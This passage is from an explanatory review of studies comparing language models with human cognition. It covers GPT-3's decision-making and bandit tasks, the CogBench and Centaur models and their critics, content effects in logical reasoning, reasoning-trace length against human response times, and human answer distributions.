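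The prompts in the appendix to Binz and Schulz's 2022 preprint make it seem even more likely that GPT-3 answered the card problem from memory. The card prompt mistakenly describes each card as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, which makes no sense for cards showing A and K, but GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer.

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Famous puzzles are especially likely to be contaminated because textbooks and websites print them with their answers. They also print the typical mistakes, so a model could learn a human-like error from text about human errors. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many explanations mention the tempting answer of ten cents, which is what GPT-3 gave. Binz and Schulz raised this problem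 themselves. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, a letter to the journal by Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), returns to it.

The test with reordered cards shows that GPT-3's first answer was not evidence that it understood the rule. GPT-3 may have remembered that answer, but poor reasoning could also have made it sensitive to the order of the cards.

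### Choosing between gambles

For the rest of the study, a program wrote the prompts and, in tasks with several rounds, added GPT-3's earlier choices and their results. The first task used over 13,000 choices between two gambles from a published dataset. Binz and Schulz measured regret, which is the expected value of the better option minus the expected value of the chosen one. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200 on average, so someone who chooses a sure $3,000 instead has a regret of $200. Only the largest of four GPT-3 models did better than chance, and it did slightly worse than people.

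Binz and Schulz also tested whether GPT-3's preferences shift as people's do, which regret doesn't show. They gave it the gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used to reveal human biases, set the temperature to 1, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

One pair of gambles tests framing. In the first, the player receives $1,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. In the second, the player receives $2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. The final sums are identical, but people gamble more when the choice mentions losses. GPT-3's probability of gambling was 0.5151 in the first version and 0.6165 in the second. The log-odds ratio expresses the difference as one number:

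$$\ln\frac{0.6165}{0.3835} - \ln\frac{0.5151}{0.4849} = 0.41$$

A positive value means the preference shifted in the same direction as in humans. In both versions, GPT-3's most probable choice was to gamble, so its top answers alone would not have shown the effect.

GPT-3 showed three of the six biases: the framing effect, the certainty effect (a preference for guaranteed outcomes), and giving too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did not show the other three, including the reflection effect. The journal version wrongly defines that effect as seeking risk with gains and avoiding it with losses, the reverse of what Kahneman and Tversky found.

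These verdicts rest on little data, and they can change from one pair of gambles to the next. When GPT-3 chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, it gave the gamble a probability of 0.28, which looks like a certainty effect. But when both chances were divided by four, to 20% and 25%, so that neither option was certain, the probability of the riskier option fell to 0.22. In people it rises, as it did for GPT-3 with another pair of gambles. GPT-3 also gave the gamble a probability of 0.69 when the $4,000 and $3,000 were losses. This is the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky reported, although the study's overall verdict was that GPT-3 lacked the reflection effect.

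Binz and Schulz argue that generated prompts rule out contamination. That is reasonable for slot machines with random payouts, but the gambles in the bias test use the same amounts and probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky's famous 1979 article. Contamination is therefore as much a concern for these gambles as it is for the vignettes.

### Earning more without exploring

In the horizon task, a player chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter fixes the first four plays, and the player then has either one free choice or six. With one choice, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better, but with six it can be better to try the less familiar machine first, because the player can use what they learn in later plays. People do this, and psychologists call it directed exploration. People also choose more erratically when they have more plays left, which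 is known as random exploration.

GPT-3's average regret was 2.72, against 3.24 for people, so it earned more. To find out how, Binz and Schulz fitted a regression to its first free choice in each game. For games in which the player had seen one machine three times and the other once, the model was

$$P(\text{less familiar machine}) = \sigma(w_1 d + w_2 h + w_3 d h + b)$$

Here $d$ is the less familiar machine's average payout so far minus the other's, $h$ is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The slope $w_2$ measures directed exploration. It is positive for people, but for GPT-3 it was −0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.27, so there was no sign that GPT-3 tried the less familiar machine more often when it had longer to benefit.

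A second regression covered games in which the player had seen each machine twice, and its slope for the payout difference was 0.18. With the other terms at zero, GPT-3 would have an 86% chance of choosing a machine that had paid $10 more on average. People's choices depend less on this difference in long games, but GPT-3's slope fell by only 0.02 in those games, which was not statistically significant. Binz and Schulz describe the result as rudimentary random exploration. That is generous, because the temperature was 0 and GPT-3 never chose at random. The apparent noise must come from features of the prompts that the regression leaves out.

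GPT-3 could do well without exploring because exploring means giving up some immediate reward. In long games, it had lower regret than people on the first free choice. People then improved more and matched GPT-3 by the end, but they had already given up reward to learn about the options.

The preprint also reports that GPT-3 strongly favoured the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. This habit would not have been visible in its total earnings. Binz and Schulz suspect that it comes partly from next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again.

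### Two strategies with the same score

In the two-step task, the player boards a spaceship for planet X or planet Y. It lands on the chosen planet 70% of the time and on the other one 30% of the time. The player then trades with one of two aliens there and receives either treasure or junk. The aliens' chances of giving treasure drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose the player boards for X, lands on Y and finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever preceded a reward, so it boards for X again. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of how the spaceships behave. The treasure was on Y, and the best way to reach Y is to board for Y, so it switches. The two strategies predict different effects on the chance of boarding for the same planet again:

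| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual landing, treasure | Higher | Higher |
| Rare landing, treasure | Higher | Lower |
| Usual landing, junk | Lower | Lower |
| Rare landing, junk | Lower | Higher |

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) point out in *CogBench* that the two strategies earn the same on average in this design. Researchers therefore can't use the total score to distinguish them, but they can use the choices made after rare landings.

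People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. In 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 followed the model-based one. After treasure, it repeated its choice less often if the landing had been rare (p < 0.001). After junk, it repeated its choice more often if the landing had been rare, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.01 in the preprint and 0.023 in the journal version, which uses a different test). When the prompt told the same story with a musician on a magic carpet, the first result held up but the second was no longer significant (p = 0.30).

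The task separates these two strategies, but it doesn't rule out a third. A player could name the planet where it last found treasure and, after finding junk, name the other planet. This rule produces every entry in the model-based column without any estimate of the 70% or the 30%. A language model could easily pick it up, because the prompt uses the same name for the spaceship's destination and the place where the treasure turned up. So GPT-3's choices are good evidence that it wasn't simply repeating rewarded actions, but much weaker evidence that it was planning deliberately.

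### Seeing and doing

In the last task, GPT-3 had to predict how many of 20 new wine casks would contain substance C. The prompt first listed 20 other casks and which of the substances A, B and C each contained, then described the causes.

In one version, A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask suggests that A is there too, which makes C more likely. Adding B by hand gives no evidence of A, so the predicted likelihood of C should be lower. In the other version, B causes A and A causes C. Adding B then makes C as likely as finding B does, so the two predictions should be equal. People's predictions follow this pattern.

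GPT-3's predictions in the first version were partly right. It predicted more casks with C after B was found than after B was added, but it did not lower its prediction when B was found to be absent. It gave the same numbers in the second version, so its predictions evidently did not depend on the prompt's description of the causes. Binz and Schulz conclude that its right answers in the first version were probably accidental. The first version alone might have suggested that GPT-3 could reason about causes.

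### One participant, many prompts

The journal version adds checks on three of the four generated tasks. For the gambles, Binz and Schulz varied the instruction, the currency and the labels of the options to make twelve prompts. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people with ten of them, and was not clearly better than chance with the other two. In the horizon task, it beat people with eleven of twelve prompts and never showed directed exploration. But it avoided the less familiar option even more when the story was about investment funds instead of slot machines.

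Other effects depend more on the format of the prompt. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested a later GPT-3 model for priming, in which people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they measured its confidence as the renormalised probability of "yes" when asked whether a string of spaced-out letters could form a word. For four-letter words, a related word raised confidence from 0.56 to 0.76 when the prompt stated that it was a word. When the related word appeared alone on a line, confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.74, so a study using only one format could have found either priming or its opposite.

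Binz and Schulz raise the unresolved question of whether a language model such as GPT-3 counts as one participant, because it is a single network, or many, because it learned from many people's writing. Their 3,200 games of the horizon task are as much data as ten people would produce, but all of it came from the same network. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, tried to create a population by switching off random parts of a network, with 50 variants for each of several small models. Human-like effects tended to be weaker in the groups than in the original models. They don't claim that such a group varies as people do, so the method can help check whether an effect is robust but can't replace a sample of participants.

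*Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, calls the GPT-3 study an admirable first step but says it unfortunately could not explain why the model succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. The commentary adds that psychologists have used such experiments on people for over a century and still have much to learn.

### CogBench

Coda-Forno and colleagues turned the method into a benchmark by giving seven experiments to 35 models from 2022 and 2023. They computed ten measures of behaviour as well as the usual performance scores. Almost every model did better than people on the horizon task, though almost none explored the way people do. In a game where players pump up a balloon and try to stop before it bursts, two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 had the same score even though one took every risk and the other took none.

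Some of the measures show how a model weighs evidence. Suppose a wheel of fortune picks urn F with a 60% chance and urn J otherwise. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. The prior odds on F are 1.5 to 1. A red ball is four times as likely to be drawn from F as from J, so drawing one raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. If a model answers 75%, its odds are 3 to 1, as if it had used the full prior but multiplied it by only 2, the square root of 4. Coda-Forno and colleagues use many such answers to estimate how much weight a model gives to the prior and to the ball. They found that all the well-known models they examined gave much more weight to the prior.

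CogBench also has a measure of metacognition. The model plays two slot machines that swap places as the better one every 20 rounds or so, and after each choice it states its confidence that it picked the better machine. With $o$ as 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$1 - (o - \tilde c)^2, \qquad \tilde c = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

This is one minus the Brier penalty, except that the formula first rescales the confidences so that the model's lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A model that states 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong gets a perfect score. Rescaling is fair to models that use only part of the scale, but it hides most of the overconfidence that the Brier score would detect. It is also sensitive to a single stray value. If that model once stated 10% for a right choice, its 90% would become 0.94 after rescaling, and its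 score on each wrong choice would drop from 1 to 0.11.

The metacognition score also depends on accuracy. If a model gives nearly every choice its top confidence, its score roughly equals its accuracy. That may partly explain why the models that did well on this task also seemed to have better metacognition. Coda-Forno and colleagues found higher metacognition scores in models trained with preference alignment, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that such training made token probabilities overconfident. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since CogBench measures stated confidence and rescales it.

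They acknowledge that decades of research support using these tasks to measure people, but that nobody has yet shown the tasks to be valid for language models. In people, for instance, risk-taking in the balloon game correlates with risky behaviour in everyday life, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for LLaMA-2.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 160 experiments, with over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices in this dataset, Psych-101, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and named the result Centaur.

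They used the log score to compare Centaur's predictions with what people chose, not with the right answer. For participants whose data were not used in training, Centaur averaged 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the others gave 56% to 57%. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

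It also did well on some experiments it had not seen. On the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, it scored 0.51, better than the psychologists' model at 0.61. On a version of the horizon task with a third option, it scored 0.42 and the psychologists' model 0.98, although the psychologists' model had been fitted to the two-option version and transferred badly.

The evidence is weaker for logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out. On questions based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. But the real test has five options per question. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur predicted people's answers slightly worse than a model that gave every option equal probability, which would score 1.61.

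Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish, because the prompt contains everything the person has done so far. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on tasks with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. In the horizon task, it earned about as much as people did and showed a similar level of directed exploration, which GPT-3 had lacked. In the two-step task, some runs were model-free, some model-based and some mixed, much as in the human sample.

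### What Centaur's critics dispute

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to answer J every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, it still outperformed those models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't understand the tasks.

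The experiment shows that Centaur can predict well without the instructions, but the conclusion goes too far. People repeat and alternate their choices in regular ways, so past choices are evidence about future ones, and there is no reason to expect a good predictor that can still see them to fall to chance. Telling Centaur to answer J is also an odd test, since the people whose choices it had to predict were never told to do so. Centaur did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it made some use of the rest of the prompt.

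An analysis in the study's preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), supports a more modest version of the criticism. When Centaur predicted each response without the participant's earlier ones, it only matched the psychologists' models. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from having those earlier responses.

Other critics object that Centaur behaves in ways no person could. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, told *Science* that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*). It could also produce response times of one millisecond. This is a serious problem for a general model of human cognition, but it matters less for the kinds of experiment on which the researchers trained Centaur. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta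 and colleagues, 2025) examined Centaur as a stand-in for human participants and concluded that it is not ready for that role.

In The New York Times (2025), Binz cited a result from economic games in Centaur's favour. Centaur predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and people show the same difference. He took this as a sign that Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. The result is at least evidence that Centaur doesn't predict just any sequence well, though a model trained on millions of human choices might be expected to do better with human players.

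The deepest disagreement is about whether Centaur explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that accurate prediction is to be expected from a large network trained on data with regular patterns and explains nothing about the mind, and recommends using Centaur for practical forecasts of behaviour instead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the same point with the two-step task, where Centaur reproduces the human mix of model-free and model-based runs but has no explicit mechanism for working out where a spaceship is likely to land. *Centaur: A model without a theory* likewise disputes the theoretical claims, though it values Psych-101 as a resource.

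Binz and colleagues' best answer is an example in which a predictor helped them find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. A reasoning model from DeepSeek generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. A formula based on this hypothesis fitted the choices worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. A formula that blended the two rules scored 71.7, so it fits as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The explanation is this formula, and the researchers used Centaur only to help find it.

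### Newer models and simulated participants

Tests of recent models on similar tasks show no simple trend towards human behaviour. The models that Hou and colleagues tested sometimes showed an effect in the same direction as humans but of a different size, and GPT-5 still sometimes made the error from the Linda problem when answering Imannezhad and colleagues' election questions.

Differences from people can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière warn against overlooking incidental obstacles, such as an awkward prompt, that stop a model from showing an ability it has. They also warn against dismissing a strategy as incompetent because people don't use it. On this view, GPT-3's failure to explore was not a fault in itself, since GPT-3 earned more than people did. Centaur, however, is meant to resemble people,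 so a memory for 256 digits counts against it, however useful such a memory might be.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories of how people choose between two options, using 50 experiments in which 25 simulated participants each made about 96 choices. Each choice was a single token sampled from Centaur at a temperature of 1. The researchers then used the theories to predict how often real people would pick each option in ten experiments not used to build them, and report that such theories can generalize to people. Testing the theories against human data avoids much of the argument about whether Centaur resembles a mind. But if Centaur lacks some human habit, the agents cannot discover it from simulated choices.

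## Model confidence and human response times in logic problems

People tend to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. These two arguments have the same form:

- All students read, and some people who read write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read, and some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

If all students are readers and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays may not include any students. For the same reason, if some readers are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. People often accept the invalid argument about essays but are much less likely to accept the one about professors. Psychologists use the term "content effect" for people's tendency to reason more accurately when their beliefs support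 the logical answer than when their beliefs conflict with it. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Content effects are useful for comparing models with people because a researcher can write new problems and change the subject matter while keeping the logic fixed. New problems avoid much of the doubt about GPT-3's answer to the classic card problem, which it may have memorised. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They later revised the study and gave the same problems to people, and the results below come from that version.

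### The same problems for people and models

The study used three tasks. In the inference task, the participant completes a sentence such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are" with "bigger than seas" or "smaller than seas". The logical answer is "bigger than seas", which is false in the real world. In the belief-consistent version, the sentence starts by supposing that seas are bigger, so the logical answer is also true. In the syllogism task, the participant judges whether an argument like those about students is valid.

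The third task was Wason's card problem, which required choosing exactly two cards. Some rules were realistic (children who are playing games must have finished their homework), and others were arbitrary (a card with a plural word must have a positive emotion on the other side). Every task also had a version with nonsense words.

In 2023, 625 people in Britain each answered one problem from each task. Another 360 took part later and were offered a £0.50 bonus for solving the card problem. The five models were DeepMind's Chinchilla, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2 (medium, large, and Flan, the large version trained to follow instructions). All five models are old now, and none wrote out any reasoning.

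On the inference task, people and models were nearly always right, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, content significantly affected the accuracy of people and all five models. The published regressions imply that the medium PaLM 2 got 85% of problems right when belief and logic agreed but only 27% when they conflicted. For Chinchilla, the figures were 75% and 44%. On the card problem, people did no better overall than someone picking two cards at random, though they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. All the models also did better with realistic rules, but for two of them the difference was only marginally significant.

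### What depends on the scoring

Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers to the syllogisms and the card problem with DC-PMI, which corrects for how probable each answer is without the question. When they rescored the answers with raw log-probabilities, several models called every syllogism valid, so those models could not show a content effect. The two that still varied their answers, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, continued to favour believable conclusions. On the card problem, raw scoring lowered some models' accuracy and greatly raised others'. The large PaLM 2 rose above 75% even on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Every model that beat chance still did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

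The scoring formula, which the researcher chooses, also affected the kinds of mistake the models made. People usually pick the two cards that the rule mentions, such as "playing video games" and "homework is done". With DC-PMI, the models made this mistake less often than people did, and more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as "eating dinner". With raw scoring, some models' mistakes looked more like people's. The models did better on realistic rules with either formula.

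### A content effect that accuracy misses

Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the gap between its two best-scoring answers:

$$\text{confidence} = s(a_1) - s(a_2)$$

Here $s$ is an answer's log-probability after the DC-PMI correction, $a_1$ is the answer with the highest score, and $a_2$ is the runner-up. In the invented Mozart table, Salzburg scored 2.7 and Vienna 1.8, so the model's confidence in Salzburg, the wrong answer, would be 0.9. A confidence near zero means the model is almost undecided.

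For the inference task, the researchers chose the answer using uncorrected log-probabilities, because the correction would have removed the influence of belief that they wanted to measure. With two options, the gap between these log-probabilities is the log-odds, so probabilities of 90% and 10% give $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. They also standardised confidence within each model, because the models trained to follow instructions produced much larger log-probabilities.

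The models were more confident on the inference and syllogism problems they got right. They were less confident when the conclusion violated beliefs and more confident when the card rules were realistic. On the inference task, content had no detectable effect on accuracy, but confidence was about 0.6 standard deviations higher on belief-consistent problems than on belief-violating ones.

Belief can affect a model's confidence on easy problems without affecting its accuracy. Suppose the logic of a problem contributes $L$ to the log-odds of the right answer, and belief adds $B$ when it agrees with that answer and subtracts $B$ when it conflicts. On an easy problem with $L = 3$ and $B = 1$, the log-odds are 4 and 2, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 98% when belief agrees and 88% when it conflicts, and is correct both times. On a hard problem with $L = 0.5$ and the same $B$,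 those probabilities fall to 82% and 38%, so the model gets the conflicting version wrong. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that the models add up evidence this way.

The inference scores were uncorrected, so the extra confidence might not be an effect on reasoning. It might reflect only a preference for sentences that are true, and therefore common, such as "puddles are smaller than seas".

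### Problems that slow people down

The average time people take to answer a logic problem is also a rough, graded measure of its difficulty. People usually take longer on problems that need more steps or have a tempting wrong answer to reject, even when they solve them. Average response time can therefore show a difference in difficulty between two problems that everyone gets right.

Lampinen and colleagues found that models were less confident on problems that took people longer, after controlling for content and for whether the answers were right. This held for the inference task (t(655) = −3.39) and for syllogisms (t(353) = −2.03). The t-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and the number in brackets reflects the amount of data. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so the evidence is solid for inference and borderline for syllogisms. On the inference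 task, a doubling of human response time was associated with a drop in model confidence of about 0.37 standard deviations.

On the card problem, model confidence had no detectable relationship with human response time or with accuracy. Response time there probably measured something else, perhaps how hard people were trying. Slower people were more accurate, and only the slowest 15%, who took over 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules. Some of the quick responses may have been guesses. Realistic problems were easier but took about 12 seconds longer on average, perhaps because they had extra sentences to read.

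The correlations on the other two tasks suggest that some problems are harder than others for both people and models, in ways that the content categories don't capture. They don't show that people and models solve the problems alike. Rare words or awkward phrasing could slow a reader and also lower a model's confidence, and the regressions didn't control for problem length. The analysis also compared times and confidence only where people and model were both right or both wrong, so it left out problems that a model solved and no person did, which are some of the clearest disagreements.

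Lampinen and colleagues point out that even a real similarity could have two origins. The models may have copied human mistakes from human text, or people and models may both have adapted to a world in which most of what they read is believable, so relying on belief usually helps. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the training data and seeing whether the content effects change.

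Binz and colleagues found a related link on a much larger scale, using the entropy of the answer distribution instead of the gap between two answers. Hick's law, an old result in psychology, is that people respond more slowly when their choices are more varied. Across nearly 4 million response times, a regression on Centaur's entropies had a conditional R² of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the original Llama. Conditional R² also includes variation explained by the regression's adjustments for differences between groups in the data, such as participants, so 0.87 is not the share explained by Centaur alone.

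### Do newer models still show content effects?

Some do. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where logic agreed or conflicted with intuition. The average gap in accuracy was 10.8 percentage points, but it varied enormously:

| Model | Logic and intuition agree | They conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
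| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |

The Qwen model is a reasoning model and has one of the largest gaps, so training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't guarantee a small one. A small gap also doesn't prove that belief has no influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to 100% in both columns, as the older models were on the inference task.

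Research on models' internal activity gives a reason to expect some influence to remain. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn logical mechanisms that work on any content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. The UFAL-CUNI system avoids the problem by using a language model to translate each argument into formal logic and a theorem prover to judge it. It was entered in a 2026 competition that penalises content effects directly. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry, the competition divides accuracy by $1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})$, where CE is the size of the content effect.

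If reasoning traces worked like human deliberation, longer traces should reduce such biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this prediction by giving models larger reasoning budgets, and its results support doubts about the comparison with human deliberation.

A reasoning model's answer probabilities provide little information once its trace has reached a final answer, so researchers have used the length of the trace instead.

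### Trace length and human effort

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's trace. They counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Of the seven kinds of problem in the journal version, arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

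According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated highly with human response time, at 0.57 on average within a kind of problem and 0.97 across the seven kinds. The lower figure is more informative, because the higher one rests on just seven points, which differ in many ways besides difficulty. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in response times between similar problems.

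Reading time can't fully explain why a model's traces correlate with people's response times. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where people chose between possible explanations, the length of a problem correlated with response time at 0.67. The traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, still correlated significantly with people's times after the researchers removed the effect of length.

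Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. Varying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and the model wrote long traces even for 2 + 2. They concluded that trace length may reflect a learned tendency to be wordy. Another critic, Dujmović, compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can correlate without any shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim people and models distribute effort similarly across problems, which doesn't require them to use the same procedure.

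Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human response times was almost identical at all three settings, which they take as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on other tasks, which weakens this evidence. They note in their methods that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails.

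The arithmetic results are better evidence. A sum such as 27 + 15 requires carrying a digit and 21 + 15 doesn't, though both are equally long to read. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern, which general wordiness wouldn't explain. But an extra step takes a person more time and a model more tokens however each performs it, so these results are still more evidence about the problems than about how people or the model solve them.

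Training also seems to matter, since copying the style of a reasoning model's traces apparently isn't enough to reproduce its correlation with human response times. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned by imitating the traces of reasoning models. The smaller models also wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

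Trace length is also a crude measure of how much work a model needs to do. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes detectors, trained on models' internal activity, that find when a model has settled on its answer. Models often kept writing after that point, and stopping them early cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more when asked to square a number than when given the harder task of adding numbers and then squaring the result.

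Still, the length of a model's reasoning trace can carry information that its answer probabilities lack. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for everyday reasoning problems that people more often got wrong. Trace length predicted human accuracy better than the gap in probability between answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, a measure much like Lampinen and colleagues' confidence. But the two measures came from different models, so the comparison doesn't show that length is a better predictor in general.

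*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote longer traces on the coloured-grid puzzles that took people longer, with modest rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But people and models differed in whether their longer attempts succeeded. As the title suggests, people tend to give up on puzzles they can't solve, while reasoning models keep writing. A short response time can therefore mean that a person found the puzzle easy or gave up, but a relatively short trace needn't mean either.

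## Comparing models with the spread of human answers

An average answer hides the differences between people. If ten people all rate a remark at 50 out of 100 for irony, they are all undecided. If five say 0 and five say 100, the average is the same but the group is split. The human answer distribution, the spread of answers a group gives to the same question, distinguishes these cases. Katherine Collins, who has studied human and machine reasoning at Cambridge, MIT and Princeton, co-wrote three studies that compare models with people in more detail than accuracy allows. The first is about the quality of individual answers, and the other two are about how answers are spread.

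### Barring the obvious answer

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people and GPT-3 to write short plans and explanations. The plans were for 28 goals, ranging from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. The explanations were for 28 events that didn't have their usual effect, such as a fall that didn't scrape someone's knees.

One group of people answered freely, and the researchers listed the nouns this group used for each prompt. A second group had to avoid the most common of those nouns, and a third had to avoid all of them. GPT-3 received the same prompts and restrictions, along with 12 or 15 worked examples. 393 raters, who didn't know which answers came from GPT-3, scored them all from 1 to 7. A system that had learned only the most predictable answer should do much worse when it has to give a different one.

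People scored higher than GPT-3 on both tasks in every condition, and GPT-3's scores fell more than theirs as the restrictions tightened. Some of its answers showed little grasp of materials. For example, it explained the unscraped knees by saying that the person's trousers were made of paper. Its scores also fell more than people's when the goal was unusual, but only on plans, not on explanations.

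If anything, GPT-3's scores are too high, because the researchers had already discarded its worst-written answers. But the restrictions may have tested instruction-following as well as inventiveness, since a model of that period could easily fail to avoid a long list of forbidden words even if it could produce another plan. Forbidding words that nobody would have used anyway would help to separate the two abilities.

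These ratings measure quality and robustness. Unlike a right-or-wrong mark, they can show that one plan is somewhat better than another. They don't measure calibration, because GPT-3's plans came with no confidence estimates to compare with the ratings.

Collins and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which a language model translates a goal into a formal language and a conventional planning program solves it. On 100 simulated tasks of stacking objects, the hybrid did far better than a language model that wrote the plans directly. The language model alone solved none of the tasks with the most constraints. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since OpenAI's Codex did the translating and GPT-Neo wrote the direct plans.

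### When people disagree with the answer key

In the second study, by Ying and colleagues, participants mostly rejected the official answer about the remark on quotations and art. The researchers used 30 items from each of their nine tests. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100 and rated their confidence in that answer on a second slider. On a yes-or-no item, an answer agreed with the official one if it fell on the same side of 50. When each option had its own slider, participants agreed with the official answer if they gave it the highest rating.

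People agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine tests. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, 73% on spotting irony and 53% on ambiguous stories. It was lowest, at 45%, on judging whether remarks were supportive. That test has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%, although the paper describes the 45% as below chance.

A model that answered exactly like a randomly chosen participant would therefore score about 70% on these tests. A model that scored 95% would match the answer key better but resemble the participants less.

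Ying and colleagues recommend replacing the single official answer with soft labels, which record how strongly people favour each answer. A soft label for a remark might be 70% supportive, 20% neutral and 10% unsupportive. A majority vote would label the same remark "supportive" and discard the views of the other 30%.

They also want each person to give a graded answer, because counting votes can't show whether people are unsure or divided. Their example is the Dress, a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. A tally of votes suggests great uncertainty, although each person is quite sure. Their own data contain similar splits, such as over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic. Many other ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and people were often confident in those too. A rating of 60 can therefore be a firm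 opinion that a remark is mildly supportive, so treating it as 60% confidence would be a mistake.

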